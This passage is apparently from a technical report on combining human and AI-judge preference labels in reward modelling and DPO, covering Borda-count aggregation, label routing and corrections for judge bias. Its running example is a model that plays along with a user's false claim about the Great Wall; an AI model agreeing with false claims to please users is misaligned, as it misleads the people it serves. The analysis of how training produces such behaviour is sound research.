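2. The predicted average win rate always rises with the answer's own score, and by the same function for every answer.
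3. An answer with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the first step to the mathematician Zermelo, who came up with it before Bradley and Terry found it independently.

In the next example, the Great Wall prompt has three answers. Answer x goes along with the claim, y corrects it warmly and z corrects it curtly. People supply 60 per cent of the labels and rank the answers x, y, z from best to worst. The judge supplies the other 40 per cent and ranks them y, z, x. Each cell shows how often the answer in that row wins.

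| | against x | against y | against z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (plays along) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| y (warm correction) | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| z (curt correction) | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

The reward model scores the warm correction (y) highest, although most labels prefer playing along (x) to it. The fitted score for y is 0.31 above that for x, so the model predicts that y beats x 58 per cent of the time, but only 40 per cent of the labels prefer y. No three scores can match all three win rates, and the fitted scores reverse the majority preference on this pair. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the policy gives the warm correction about 95 per cent of the time.

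If no comparison includes z, only the 60–40 split between x and y remains. x then scores higher than y, and the same β makes the policy play along 98 per cent of the time. Including z or leaving it out can therefore change which source's preference the policy follows, even though hardly anyone wants z. When the developer draws the answers for each comparison independently, y wins if z makes up more than 20 per cent of the draws, and x wins if it makes up less.

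This is one way to get intermediate behaviour. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as rewarding broad acceptability, which helps compromises and hurts answers that divide opinion. Critics usually object that it also favours bland answers. In the example, x loses even though it beats both rivals head to head. If each pair were labelled with its majority verdict instead, the rule would count pairwise victories, and x would win with two. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that standard preference training implements Borda count even when its designers mean to stay neutral.

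*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to DPO, where Borda count determines which answers gain most relative to the reference model. The researchers also tested how often the choice of comparisons matters, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups valued each option, then varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking could change on 306 questions, about 20 per cent, and the top option on 136. In half of the cases, shifting less than 23 per cent of the draws was enough. These results were calculated from survey data without training a model, but the effect appeared with real groups rather than ones contrived to produce it.

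### Borda count and average benefit

A developer might instead want the answer with the highest *expected utility*, the benefit averaged over everyone whose judgement counts. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The information distracts them slightly but greatly benefits the minority who need it. Including it therefore has the higher expected utility, even though pooled preferences favour leaving it out.

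The difference arises because Borda count converts each source's utility for an answer into a percentile among all the answers before averaging. However strongly a source feels about an answer, the answer's score can't go beyond the top or bottom percentile. This limits the influence of a source with extreme views. It also means that an AI judge's strong objection to a dangerous answer counts no more than a mild dislike would, if either would put the answer last.

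Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rules produce the same ranking when hidden context adds noise to each answer's utility that is drawn independently from the same distribution. Random disagreement roughly meets this condition, but systematic disagreement, such as a judge's preference for long answers, does not.

More labels of the same kind would not recover the average utility. Suppose two sources compare a and b, and a is worth 0 to both. In one case, b is worth 3 to the first source and -1 to the second. In another, b is worth 1 to the first and -3 to the second. If each source supplies half the labels and always picks the option it prefers, the labels split evenly in both cases, even though b is better on average in the first case and worse in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can always recover the average from anonymous comparisons.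 Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any model in which the chance of a choice varies smoothly with the difference in utility.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the possible loss as the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility. Halpern and colleagues give its bounds for utilities between 0 and 1, where η describes how sharply labellers' choices follow their utilities. When η is large, a policy that always gives the Borda winner can do worse than the best policy by a factor of at least about η. Any method that uses one comparison per labeller can do worse by a factor of about η/2. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy whose answers no rival policy would beat on average, matches that limit in its worst case. In the three-answer example, it would choose x every time. These bounds describe the worst case across all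 populations, so they don't show that Nash learning would serve any particular group of people better.

### An incentive to misreport

Under Borda count, labellers can sometimes get what they want by lying about their second choice. The people in the example prefer x, y, z in that order and end up with y. If they claimed to prefer x, z, y, then y (the warm correction) would win only the judge's labels, and its total would fall from 1.4 to 0.8. The total for z (the curt correction) would rise to 1.0, and x would win with its original 1.2.

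Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive but give no evidence that labellers act on it. A paid annotator who sees a few hundred unrelated pairs has little reason to, but a group with a stake in the outcome might act on it, as might whoever writes the AI judge's instructions. Methods designed for diverse preferences are also vulnerable. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examines two and shows that, in the worst case, a single strategic labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In its example, the labeller exaggerates a preference about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone.

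### Giving each answer a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning* as a way to detect hidden context. The range of scores for each answer should cover what different labellers or standards would have given. In one version, each answer gets a mean μ and a variance s², and the predicted chance that a beats b is

Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training adjusts the means and variances to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. A second version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. An answer that wins easily by one standard and loses badly by another should get a wide spread, even with unlimited data.

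They summarise a dataset with an explained-variance measure:

r² = (variance of the mean scores) / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within an answer)

The r² is the share of the variation in scores that the prompt and answer account for. At an r² of 0.53, hidden context accounts for the other 47 per cent, by the model's estimate.

To test the method, they fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people had labelled half of the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The first attempt produced little conflict. Most prompts in the helpfulness half were ordinary requests, and most in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so the models learned to apply the matching standard to each kind of prompt. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard.

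As a result, humans labelled ordinary requests for helpfulness while the AI labelled them for harmlessness, and the two standards were swapped on hostile requests. The data does mix human and AI labels, but the conflict comes from the instructions rather than from a difference in judgement. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the original labeller, it agreed with that person on 63 per cent of pairs.

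The researchers then scored 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair contained one safe answer and one harmful one. They also measured how often each reward model agreed with people about which answer to an ordinary request was more helpful. For the "cautious" rows, they ranked each answer by a score near the bottom of its range (the 1st percentile) instead of by its mean.

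| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

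Averaged over many prompts, the standard model trained on both sets of labels falls about midway between the two specialists. On any single prompt, though, it ranks one answer above the other, so a policy trained on its scores with a low β would tend to answer some jailbreak prompts harmfully nearly every time and others safely nearly every time. A tester who looked only at the 25 per cent figure could mistake this for an output mixture.

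The conflict did show in the spread of scores. In the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for both together. In the categorical version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because the two versions give such different values on the same data, an r² means little unless it is compared with another from the same version.

The evidence that caution makes the model safer is weaker. Before the cautious ranking, both distributional models preferred the harmful answer more often than the standard model did. With it, the categorical model preferred the harmful answer nearly 12 points less often than the standard model, and the other distributional model about 5 points less often. The sample gives each rate a margin of error of about five to seven points. The researchers also tested only the reward models and didn't train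 a chatbot on the scores. On ordinary requests, the cautious ranking was only about two points less accurate than the standard model.

### When the prediction fails

In the first attempt with HH-RLHF, the simple average fails for the most common reason, which is that the prompt indicates which standard applies. The formula still works if α stands for the human share of labels on that kind of prompt. Suppose people supply half of the labels overall, but 90 per cent of those on friendly chats and 10 per cent of those on homework questions. With the original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, 75 per cent of the labels on chats favour playing along, against 35 per cent on homework. At β = 0.1 and with an even reference model, the policy would be context-dependent, agreeing with nearly every chatting user and correcting nearly every student. The pooled figure of 55 per cent would instead lead us to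 predict 88 per cent agreement with both groups.

Comparisons also depart from the theorem when a language model that repeats itself writes the answers. If it writes many near-copies of the curt correction, z becomes a more frequent opponent, and the warm correction can win for that reason alone. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. The developer must then decide what counts as close. If comparisons are selected in another way, such as by showing certain pairs much more often than others, the scores need not follow Borda count at all.

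A third failure comes from the limits of the reward model. Suppose it can score answers only by length, and all labellers prefer a very long answer to either of two short ones, but prefer the shorter of those two. The model learns to score longer answers higher, so it misranks the two short answers despite unanimous labels. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that this can happen to any reward model that adds up weighted features, and to some more flexible ones. Pooling a large set of AI labels that favour length could therefore make the reward model misrank two answers even when people and the AI judge agree on which is better.

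Even an unlimited reward model cannot fit every set of preferences. Dong and colleagues give an example with three answers. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in two-thirds of the labels. To fit these labels, each winner would have to score log 2 (about 0.69) higher than the loser, but the score differences around a loop must add up to zero. Two sources with one fixed ranking each could not produce such a loop, because the majority label for every disputed pair would follow the larger source's ranking. But people seldom share one ranking, so the human labels can themselves contain loops.

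Dong and colleagues split a reward model's error into a part caused by differences between answers that the model does not distinguish and a part caused by preferences that no single score can fit. As the model distinguishes more answers, the first part shrinks and the second can grow. They found this pattern in human ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, and total error was often lowest for a model that made an intermediate number of distinctions. The rise in total error beyond that point probably reflects imperfect fitting, because a model that keeps every distinction of a coarser one can always produce the same scores, so with ideal fitting its error would be no higher.

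### If the labels record their source

Much of the theory assumes that nobody knows who produced each label. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of labeller requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise comparisons. A developer who combines human and AI feedback has an easier problem, because they know the source of each label when it is made and only need to record it.

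Shirali and colleagues study what such information makes possible when the goal is to recover the average of the sources' scores. In one method, every source labels every pair, and DPO trains only on the pairs where all of them agree. In the original Great Wall example, people and the judge would both choose to play along 24 per cent of the time and both choose the correction 14 per cent of the time. The log-odds of 24 to 14 are 0.54, exactly the sum of the two sources' separate gaps, and half of that is the average gap of 0.27. The method discards the other 62 per cent of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of labeller, no DPO-style loss can reliably recover the average and also use pairs on which the types disagree.

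The researchers tested this on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of labeller, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Training on pooled, anonymous labels gave a reward model that agreed with the average score on 89.6 per cent of test pairs, and a DPO policy that agreed on 67.4 per cent. Training on unanimous labels raised these figures to 93.9 and 71.7 per cent. However, to get a unanimous label for every pair, the researchers redrew the simulated choices until all three agreed. This would be expensive with people, and impossible with a judge that always gives the same label for the same pair.

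They suggest instead fitting a separate reward model to each type, averaging the scores and relabeling the data with the result. This uses every label but requires training and storing one reward model per type, so two for people and one AI judge.

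## Deciding which comparisons people should label

A developer who can afford only a limited number of human labels has to decide how to use them. The developer can have both people and an AI judge label every comparison and pool the results, or send selected comparisons to people and leave the rest to the judge. A developer who cares about differences between users can instead give people the comparisons where the judge is probably wrong about a particular person's preference. This choice determines what share of the labels on each kind of prompt comes from people, and therefore whether the trained model tends to follow people or the judge on those prompts.

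### Labelling everything twice

If people and the judge each label every pair once, people supply half the labels on every kind of prompt. The model then can't learn to follow people on friendly chats and the judge on homework just because each source labelled only one kind of prompt. But the judge gets half the weight even on prompts it judges badly. If a person picks an answer outright and the judge gives it a 30 per cent chance, the average is 65 per cent and the score gap is 0.62. If the judge is certain of the opposite answer, the two labels cancel.

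Having both people and an AI label every comparison saves no human work, so it only makes sense as a training method if the pooled labels train a better model than human labels alone. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a small Google model that summarises Reddit posts. One reward model learned from the human labels in an OpenAI dataset of 92,000 comparisons. Another learned from those labels plus labels on the same dataset by PaLM 2 L, a much larger model. The paper also mentions newly generated summaries, but it is unclear whether PaLM 2 L labelled those too. After reinforcement learning, people preferred the model trained with both kinds of label to the starting model 71 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the model trained with human labels alone.

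That difference is not statistically significant, and raters who compared the two trained models directly chose the pooled one 48 per cent of the time. But the test could easily have missed a real difference, because reliably detecting a three-point gap takes roughly 3,500 independent comparisons per model, and all the human evaluations in the paper together used about 2,000 examples. The gap also widens after correcting for length. Trained summarisers tend to write longer summaries, which can sway raters, so Lee and colleagues estimated how often each model would win if its summaries were as long as the starting model's. The pooled model's win rate fell to 61 per cent and the other's to 67 per cent. Lee and colleagues report no significance test for this wider gap.

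So the experiment gives no reason to expect pooling to help, and only weak reason to expect it to hurt. It is also old, since PaLM 2 dates from 2023. Banerjee and colleagues' much more recent mixtures also mostly did worse than the better single source, but the two sources labelled different prompts, so that work did not test double labelling. Lee and colleagues suggest two set-ups they did not try. One uses far more AI labels than human ones. The other trains on AI labels first, then collects human labels on the resulting model's answers, so that people judge the mistakes the model still makes.

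### Sending chosen comparisons to people

Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, describes a way to choose which pairs people should label. It comes from Ai2, a research institute that publishes open models and datasets, and starts from MultiPref, a dataset of more than 10,000 comparisons that both crowdworkers and GPT-4 labelled. Because every pair has both labels, the researchers can build any mixture they like and see how well it works. The method has four steps:

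1. Describe each mixture by counting the pairs with certain features that it takes from people. The features include the length of the prompt and the similarity of the two answers.
2. Train reward models on a set of mixtures and score them on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model prefers the better answer.
3. Fit a quadratic regression that predicts the RewardBench score from the counts.
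4. Simulate many new mixtures, predict a score for each without training anything, and keep the one with the highest prediction.

The squared terms allow for extra human labels to stop helping. In an invented example with one feature, the predicted score is 70 + 8h − 10h², where h is the share of complex prompts that people label. The score is 70 with no human labels, 71.6 when people label 40 per cent of the complex prompts, and 68 when they label all of them. Without the squared term, the model could only recommend that people label all of the complex prompts or none of them.

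On MultiPref, a mixture with about 37 per cent human labels beat the all-human version on RewardBench. Miranda reports similar patterns on the Helpsteer2, ChatArena and AlpacaFarm datasets. People had already labelled every pair in MultiPref, so the mixture saved no money there. A developer saves money only by applying the fitted regression to new pairs that nobody has labelled.

Human labels helped most on pairs whose prompts raised moderate safety concerns or were moderately complex, with several goals or constraints. Miranda tentatively suggests that simple prompts don't need human labels, while very complex ones may be as hard for people as for the model. A developer who sends only the most difficult prompts to people may therefore waste part of the budget.

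The researchers fitted their regression to RewardBench scores and then reported gains on the same benchmark, so some of those gains may not carry over to other tests. If the benchmark's answer key shares a bias with GPT-4, the method will also send too many pairs to GPT-4.

A second limitation matters more here. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Should We Listen to More?* that the experiments covered only reward models and best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. This selection leaves the language model unchanged, so the experiments don't show how a policy would behave after DPO or reinforcement learning on the mixed labels. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) doesn't address this question either, because it works out how to spend a labelling budget to estimate a statistical quantity precisely.

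Routing by prompt can make the policy's behaviour depend on context, because people give nearly all the labels on some kinds of prompt and the judge gives nearly all on others. In the Great Wall example, if people label every complex prompt and the judge every simple one, the policy would tend to go along with the claim when it appears inside a long request and correct it when a user states it plainly. The reward model could still score well on average, which is a reason to check the policy as well. Before routing, a developer can have both sources label a sample of each kind of prompt and check whether they tend to prefer opposite behaviours.

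Human labels can also influence the labels on pairs that people never see. For each new pair, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) retrieves similar pairs that people have labelled and puts them in the AI judges' prompt as examples. It then combines repeated verdicts from several strong models. If this works, the judges' preferences move closer to people's, and the human and AI labels conflict less when pooled. But examples don't always help. In Lee and colleagues' tests on summaries, PaLM 2 L agreed with people on 78.0 per cent of pairs with no examples and on 76.8 per cent with two. They had picked those examples by hand to cover a range of topics, not for their similarity to the pair being judged, and newer judges may make better use of examples.

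### When the judge knows some people better than others

So far we have treated people as a single source of feedback. A judge may predict most users' preferences well and a few users' badly, and an average agreement rate would hide this. Ding and colleagues propose Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, a method that chooses which people to ask as well as which pairs to show them.

The method starts with a set of personas, which are written profiles of users, and pairs of answers for each persona. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, reads a profile and gives a probability p that this persona prefers the first answer. The persona's true label Y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The error is the *Brier loss*, (p − Y)². A prediction of 0.9 costs 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. Each persona then gets a utility, which measures how well the training labels represent it:

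U = 1 − (total expected loss on pairs without a human label) / (number of pairs)

A human label counts as perfectly accurate, so it removes the loss on its pair. With no human labels, a model that always output 50–50 would score 0.75.

The developer next decides how to add up the utilities. The total welfare is

W = Σ wᵢ (Uᵢ + 0.5)^ρ / ρ

where wᵢ is the weight of persona i and ρ is at most 1 (at ρ = 0, a logarithm replaces the power). At ρ = 1, welfare is a weighted average. Lower values favour personas that the labels represent badly. At ρ = −5, the setting for the main results, a small improvement for a persona at 0.77 counts about 26 per cent more than the same improvement for one at 0.82. The weights serve a separate purpose. The maker of a tutoring app, for example, might double the weight of users who prefer guided questions to short answers, even if the model already predicts their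 choices well.

The loss on a pair can't be calculated until a person labels it, so Ding and colleagues estimate it with three larger models. If the small model gives the first answer a probability of p and the larger models give it an average probability of μ, the expected loss is μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p². When p is 0.9, the expected loss is 0.09 if μ is also 0.9, but 0.57 if μ is 0.3. The pair with the higher expected loss is a much better use of a human label.

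A greedy algorithm selects the pairs. It picks the pair whose label would add most to the estimated welfare, updates that persona's utility, and repeats until the budget runs out. Ding and colleagues prove that this finds the best overall choice given the estimates, which greedy methods often fail to do. It works because a label for one persona doesn't change the value of a label for another, and each further label for the same persona adds no more than the one before. The proof doesn't cover errors in the estimates.

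DPO then treats the selected human labels as outright wins and uses the small model's probability as a soft label for every other pair, so each pair has only one label. The policy starts as the same small model, and its prompt includes the persona's profile in training and testing.

Ding and colleagues trained on four collections of personas. With true labels on 20 per cent of comparisons, their method recovered 75 to 86 per cent of the gap between a policy trained only on AI labels and one trained only on true labels. With the same welfare settings, picking the pairs the small model was least certain about recovered 40 to 49 per cent. The scores for the Africa collection were as follows:

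| Training labels | Average score of the labels | Trained policy's score on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All AI | 81.9% | 83.4% |
| 20% true, chosen at random | 85.5% | 84.1% |
| 20% true, where the model was least certain | 86.8% | 84.1% |
| 20% true, chosen by Ding and colleagues' method | 90.2% | 84.8% |
| All true | 100% | 85.0% |

The percentage of the gap recovered is a poor guide to what another model would gain. The whole gap between all-AI and all-true labels is less than two points here, so recovering 86 per cent of it means a gain of 1.4 points. On two of the collections, Llama-3.1-8B gained more (1.8 to 2.1 points) but recovered only 28.5 to 33.1 per cent of a much wider gap. The percentage also depends on the measure, since the same Llama runs recover 53 to 61 per cent if we count only how often the policies favour the right answer and ignore how confident they are.

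The conflict in these training experiments was between two sets of AI labels, because no real person supplied any. The personas were synthetic, a language model produced their "true" preferences, and asking a person for a label meant looking up a stored one. Another model's labels may also be easier for the three larger models to predict than real people's choices.

Ding and colleagues tested the selection step, without any training, on survey answers from real Americans. The small model's predictions scored 42 to 44 per cent, while giving every option an equal chance would have scored 60 to 67 per cent on questions with three to five options. Using real answers for a fifth of the questions raised the score to 58 to 60 per cent when their method chose the questions, and to 54 or 55 per cent when the questions were chosen at random. Using the same number of real answers and equal chances for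 the remaining questions would have scored at least 68 per cent. When a judge is this confidently wrong, discounting or dropping its labels matters more than how the human labels are chosen.

A better judge can also replace some human labels. In the Africa collection, using the three larger models' average probability instead of the small model's raised the labels' score from 81.9 to 85.3 per cent, almost as much as adding true labels for a random fifth of pairs. It also made careful selection less useful. At equal weights and ρ = 1, the method's advantage over random selection fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 when the larger models, rather than the small one, filled in the remaining labels. Part of that drop is expected, because the method had picked its pairs to fix the small model's errors. These figures describe only the labels, and Ding and colleagues did not train policies on the larger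 models' probabilities.

### From better labels to better behaviour

The table shows that choosing the pairs on which the model was least certain produced labels that scored 1.3 points higher than choosing pairs at random, but the trained policies scored the same. A true label removes all the error on its own pair, so the labels' score rises automatically. The policy improves on new pairs only if it learns something general from that label.

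In each collection, Ding and colleagues picked a tenth of the personas at random as the designated group and doubled their weight. At ρ = 1, this sent more than a third of the human labels to the group and raised its label score by 9 to 10 points. After training, the policy's predictions for the group were 0.1 points worse in both collections where they checked. A difference that small could be noise from a single training run, but the better labels produced no visible improvement. If a developer promises a group better treatment because it supplied more of the labels, the trained model may not provide it.

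Reward-model scores can also be misleading, which matters because the routing method uses them to select mixtures. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models on AI labels from different judge prompts. One agreed with people on 77.9 per cent of test pairs and the other on 74.2 per cent. After reinforcement learning, people preferred the summaries from the policy trained with the less accurate reward model 59 per cent of the time. This compares only one pair of policies, so it shows that a less accurate reward model can produce a better policy, but not how often that happens.

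Even a test of the trained policy may be a poor guide to what it writes. Ding and colleagues' main score uses the preference implied by DPO, which depends on how far training has shifted the odds between two fixed answers. Suppose the policy has an implied preference of 62 per cent for the answer a persona likes. At β = 0.1, training has multiplied the odds of that answer against the other by about 134. If the starting model wrote the other answer a thousand times as often, the trained policy still writes it about seven and a half times as often. This counts as a success under the score, although the user is much more likely to get the answer they like less.

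Ding and colleagues also had thirteen people, who did not know which policy had produced which answer, rank four answers by how well they suited a written profile. The policy trained with the method's labels had an average rank of 2.30, close to the 2.31 of the policy trained on all true labels and better than random selection at 2.75. But the policy trained on all true labels came first more often, 38 per cent of the time against 27 per cent. These rankings are better evidence about behaviour than the main score, but there were only 128 of them, all of selected examples, and the raters were guessing what somebody else would like. The rated policies also came from an earlier version of the training, which turned the AI's probabilities into outright wins.

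### When each choice makes sense

Labelling every pair twice is worth the money when the dataset is small or when the developer needs both labels on each pair, for example to train only on pairs where the sources agree. Otherwise, it is enough to label a sample twice. The developer can use that sample to measure disagreement, to train a routing model and, as the next section explains, to help correct the judge's errors.

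Routing suits a large pool of prompts in which the judge errs mostly on kinds of prompt that a developer can recognise in advance. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues estimate, 100,000 human-labelled comparisons would cost about $130,000, and a mixture with 37 per cent human labels about $49,000. A pilot in which people label 10,000 pairs costs another $13,000, plus the computing for many small reward models, so routing makes little sense for a dataset not much bigger than the pilot. Routing is also safer when people and the judge tend to favour the same kinds of response on the prompts that go to the judge. If they favour opposite kinds, the developer is choosing the judge's standard over people's for those prompts, regardless of the benchmark score.

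Allocating labels by person makes sense when the finished product will have information about the user, such as a profile or past chats. Without it, a policy can't give two people different answers to the same prompt, and training averages their conflicting labels again. The developer also needs some real labels from the people concerned, to check that larger models can predict where the judge misrepresents those people.

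If none of this information is available, random selection is a reasonable default. It keeps the share of human labels roughly equal across prompts and people, so it doesn't create new differences between contexts. It also did better than two published methods for choosing informative pairs when Ding and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B.

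## Correcting random and systematic errors in AI labels

Random errors in an AI judge's labels weaken a preference without changing its direction, so a developer who knows how often these errors happen can scale the preference back up. Scaling also amplifies systematic errors, such as a bias towards long answers. To remove those, the developer needs a sample of pairs of answers that both people and the judge have labelled.

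### Random flips

Suppose people prefer answer a to answer b with probability p, and the judge reproduces that preference except that it reverses a share ε of the labels at random. The recorded labels then favour a with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, this comes to 0.68. Answer a still ranks first, but the score gap that a reward model learns falls from 1.39 to 0.75. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO learns the same weakened preference. The order stays the same as long as ε is below one half. This also holds for three or more answers, because a constant flip rate shrinks every win rate's distance from one half by the same factor, which leaves the Borda ranking unchanged.

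With a low β, the policy may behave almost identically at 0.68 and 0.8, since it gives response a nearly every time in both cases. The flips matter more when another source disagrees, because random errors in one source can shift the policy towards the response the other favours. In the Great Wall example, an even pool of human and AI labels favoured playing along 55 per cent of the time. If careless labelling reverses a fifth of the human labels, the human figure drops from 80 to 68 per cent and the pooled figure to 49. With β = 0.1 and an even reference model, the policy then plays along 40 per cent of the time instead of 88.

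### Undoing the flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the DPO loss so that the flips cancel on average. For each pair, their method computes the loss for the recorded label and the loss that the opposite label would have given, and combines them:

[(1 − ε) × loss(recorded) − ε × loss(opposite)] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.2, each label adds 4/3 to the total for its own side and subtracts 1/3 from the total for the other side. If 68 of 100 labels favour a and 32 favour b, the total for a is 68 × 4/3 − 32 × 1/3 = 80 and the total for b is 20, which was the split before the flips.

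Conservative DPO, an older remedy, adds the second loss instead of subtracting it, which is equivalent to treating every label as 80 per cent certain. This discourages overconfidence but shrinks the preference a second time, from 0.68 to 0.61.

Robust DPO makes sampling error larger. To recover p, we subtract ε from the recorded share and divide by 1 − 2ε, and the division also enlarges any chance error in that share. The error grows 1.7-fold at ε = 0.2 and fivefold at ε = 0.4. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a matching result for the trained policy, whose error has an upper bound proportional to

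1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of labels. Because the bound falls only with the square root of n, keeping it constant takes 2.8 times as many labels at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. This form of the bound holds for a simplified class of policies. For neural networks, the bound also contains a term that more labels do not remove.

In their main experiment, the researchers flipped each label in 10,000 preference pairs with probability 0.4, then used the pairs to train a small model (GPT-2 large) to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier scored the results from 0 to 1. After 1,000 training steps, ordinary DPO scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. The researchers knew the flip rate in this experiment because they had set it, but for real labels from Anthropic's helpfulness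 and harmlessness data, they tried four values for the flip rate and kept 0.1, which did best on part of the test set. Robust DPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51.2 per cent over the starting model, compared with 45.8 per cent for ordinary DPO.

Correcting for random flips does not help with a systematic error. Random flips always move a preference towards one half, so robust DPO always moves it away from one half. If a judge chooses the longer answer 72 per cent of the time and people choose it 55 per cent of the time, robust DPO with an assumed flip rate of ε = 0.1 raises the judge's 72 per cent to 77.5, which is further from the human rate.

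### Estimating which labels are wrong

A single flip rate is also unrealistic because a judge makes more mistakes on some pairs than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives each pair its own rate. It estimates this rate with a logistic regression on the answers' lengths, their probabilities under the policy, and their implied DPO scores. Training alternates between updating the regression and updating the policy.

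If q is the policy's current probability for the recorded label and ε is the pair's estimated flip rate, the loss is −log[(1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q)]. When ε is 0.5, the label has no effect. When ε is above 0.5, the label pushes the policy toward the opposite label. At the start of training, when q is 0.5, a pair with an ε of 0.8 pushes the policy away from its recorded label as hard as a pair with an ε of 0.2 pushes the policy toward its own.

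Xu and colleagues flipped 40 per cent of the labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI preferences, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the result. The policy trained with their method ranked 78.9 per cent of clean test pairs correctly, against 66.6 per cent for the best other method. Robust DPO, which applies a uniform correction, scored 64.0 per cent, slightly below ordinary DPO's 65.0, so its correction didn't help when the flips depended on the pair. But Xu and colleagues chose which labels to flip with a formula of the same type as the regression in their method, which favours that method. When they trained a smaller model, Pythia-1B, on the original labels, their method ranked 73.1 per cent of test pairs correctly, against 68.2 per cent for ordinary DPO, but the two policies' win rates were almost equal.

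The method is also poorly suited to correcting length bias. Its regression uses the average length of the two answers and the size of the difference between them, but not which answer is longer. It can therefore learn that labels are unreliable when lengths differ a lot, but not that a label favoring the longer answer should be trusted less than one favoring the shorter answer. And because the method uses no trusted labels, it can only detect flips that conflict with patterns in the rest of the data, so it can't distinguish a bias that runs through the whole dataset from a genuine preference.

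The same problem affects filtering, which discards suspect pairs. Liang and colleagues repeatedly train a policy and drop the pairs with the largest losses, and they show that the ordinary DPO loss is a poor guide to which labels are wrong. Suppose 30 per cent of labels are flipped and people prefer the better answer only 60 per cent of the time. Correct labels are then sure to have smaller losses than flipped ones only once the policy's predictions are within four percentage points of their final values. Their own loss reduces the influence of labels that conflict strongly with the policy's predictions, and they report that win rates fell by at most 4 per cent when they flipped 40 per cent of labels. In a pool of mostly AI labels, though, the labels that conflict with the policy's predictions on disputed points could well be the human ones, and filtering would remove them.

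### Subtracting a systematic bias

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use trusted labels to correct the judge. Their method, debiased DPO, requires a large set of pairs with AI labels and a smaller set that people and the judge have both labelled. It has four steps:

1. Compute the average DPO loss on the large set, using the AI labels.
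2. On each doubly labelled pair, compute the loss with the AI label and again with the human label. The average difference estimates how far the AI labels distort the loss.
3. If a different model wrote the answers in the smaller set, weight each pair by how much more or less likely the first set's model is to write those two answers.
4. Subtract the estimated distortion from the loss in step 1, and train the policy on the result.

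Suppose the AI judge prefers the longer answer in 72 per cent of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs, labelled by both the judge and people, the judge prefers the longer answer in 70 per cent and people prefer it in 55 per cent. Pooling the 500 human labels with the 10,000 AI labels gives (7,200 + 275) / 10,500, or 71 per cent, so the human labels barely change the rate. The correction instead subtracts the 15-point difference on the shared pairs from 72 per cent, which gives 57 per cent.

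A low β still exaggerates the corrected rate. If we treat "longer" and "shorter" as two answers that the reference model gives equally often, then at β = 0.1 a 57 per cent preference for the longer one makes the policy choose it 94 per cent of the time.

The full method corrects the loss, so the developer doesn't have to know that length is the problem. On pairs where the two labels agree, the two losses in step 2 cancel. Where they disagree, the correction pushes the policy towards the human choice, and the policy learns whatever features those disagreements have in common. This push has constant strength, whereas the push from an ordinary DPO label weakens as the policy comes to favour the labelled choice. A large network could in principle keep shifting towards the human choice on those few pairs without limit. The proofs rule this out by assuming bounded scores.

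### How many human labels the correction needs

Subtracting an estimated bias adds the sampling error of that estimate, which grows as people and the judge disagree more often. In the example, the 500 human labels alone would give 55 per cent with a standard error of 2.2 points. If people and the judge disagree on 15 per cent of pairs, the lowest rate possible with a 15-point difference, the corrected figure has a standard error of 1.7 points. At 26 per cent disagreement, it is no more precise than the human labels alone. At 40 per cent, its standard error is 2.8 points, and the developer would get a more precise estimate by discarding the AI labels.

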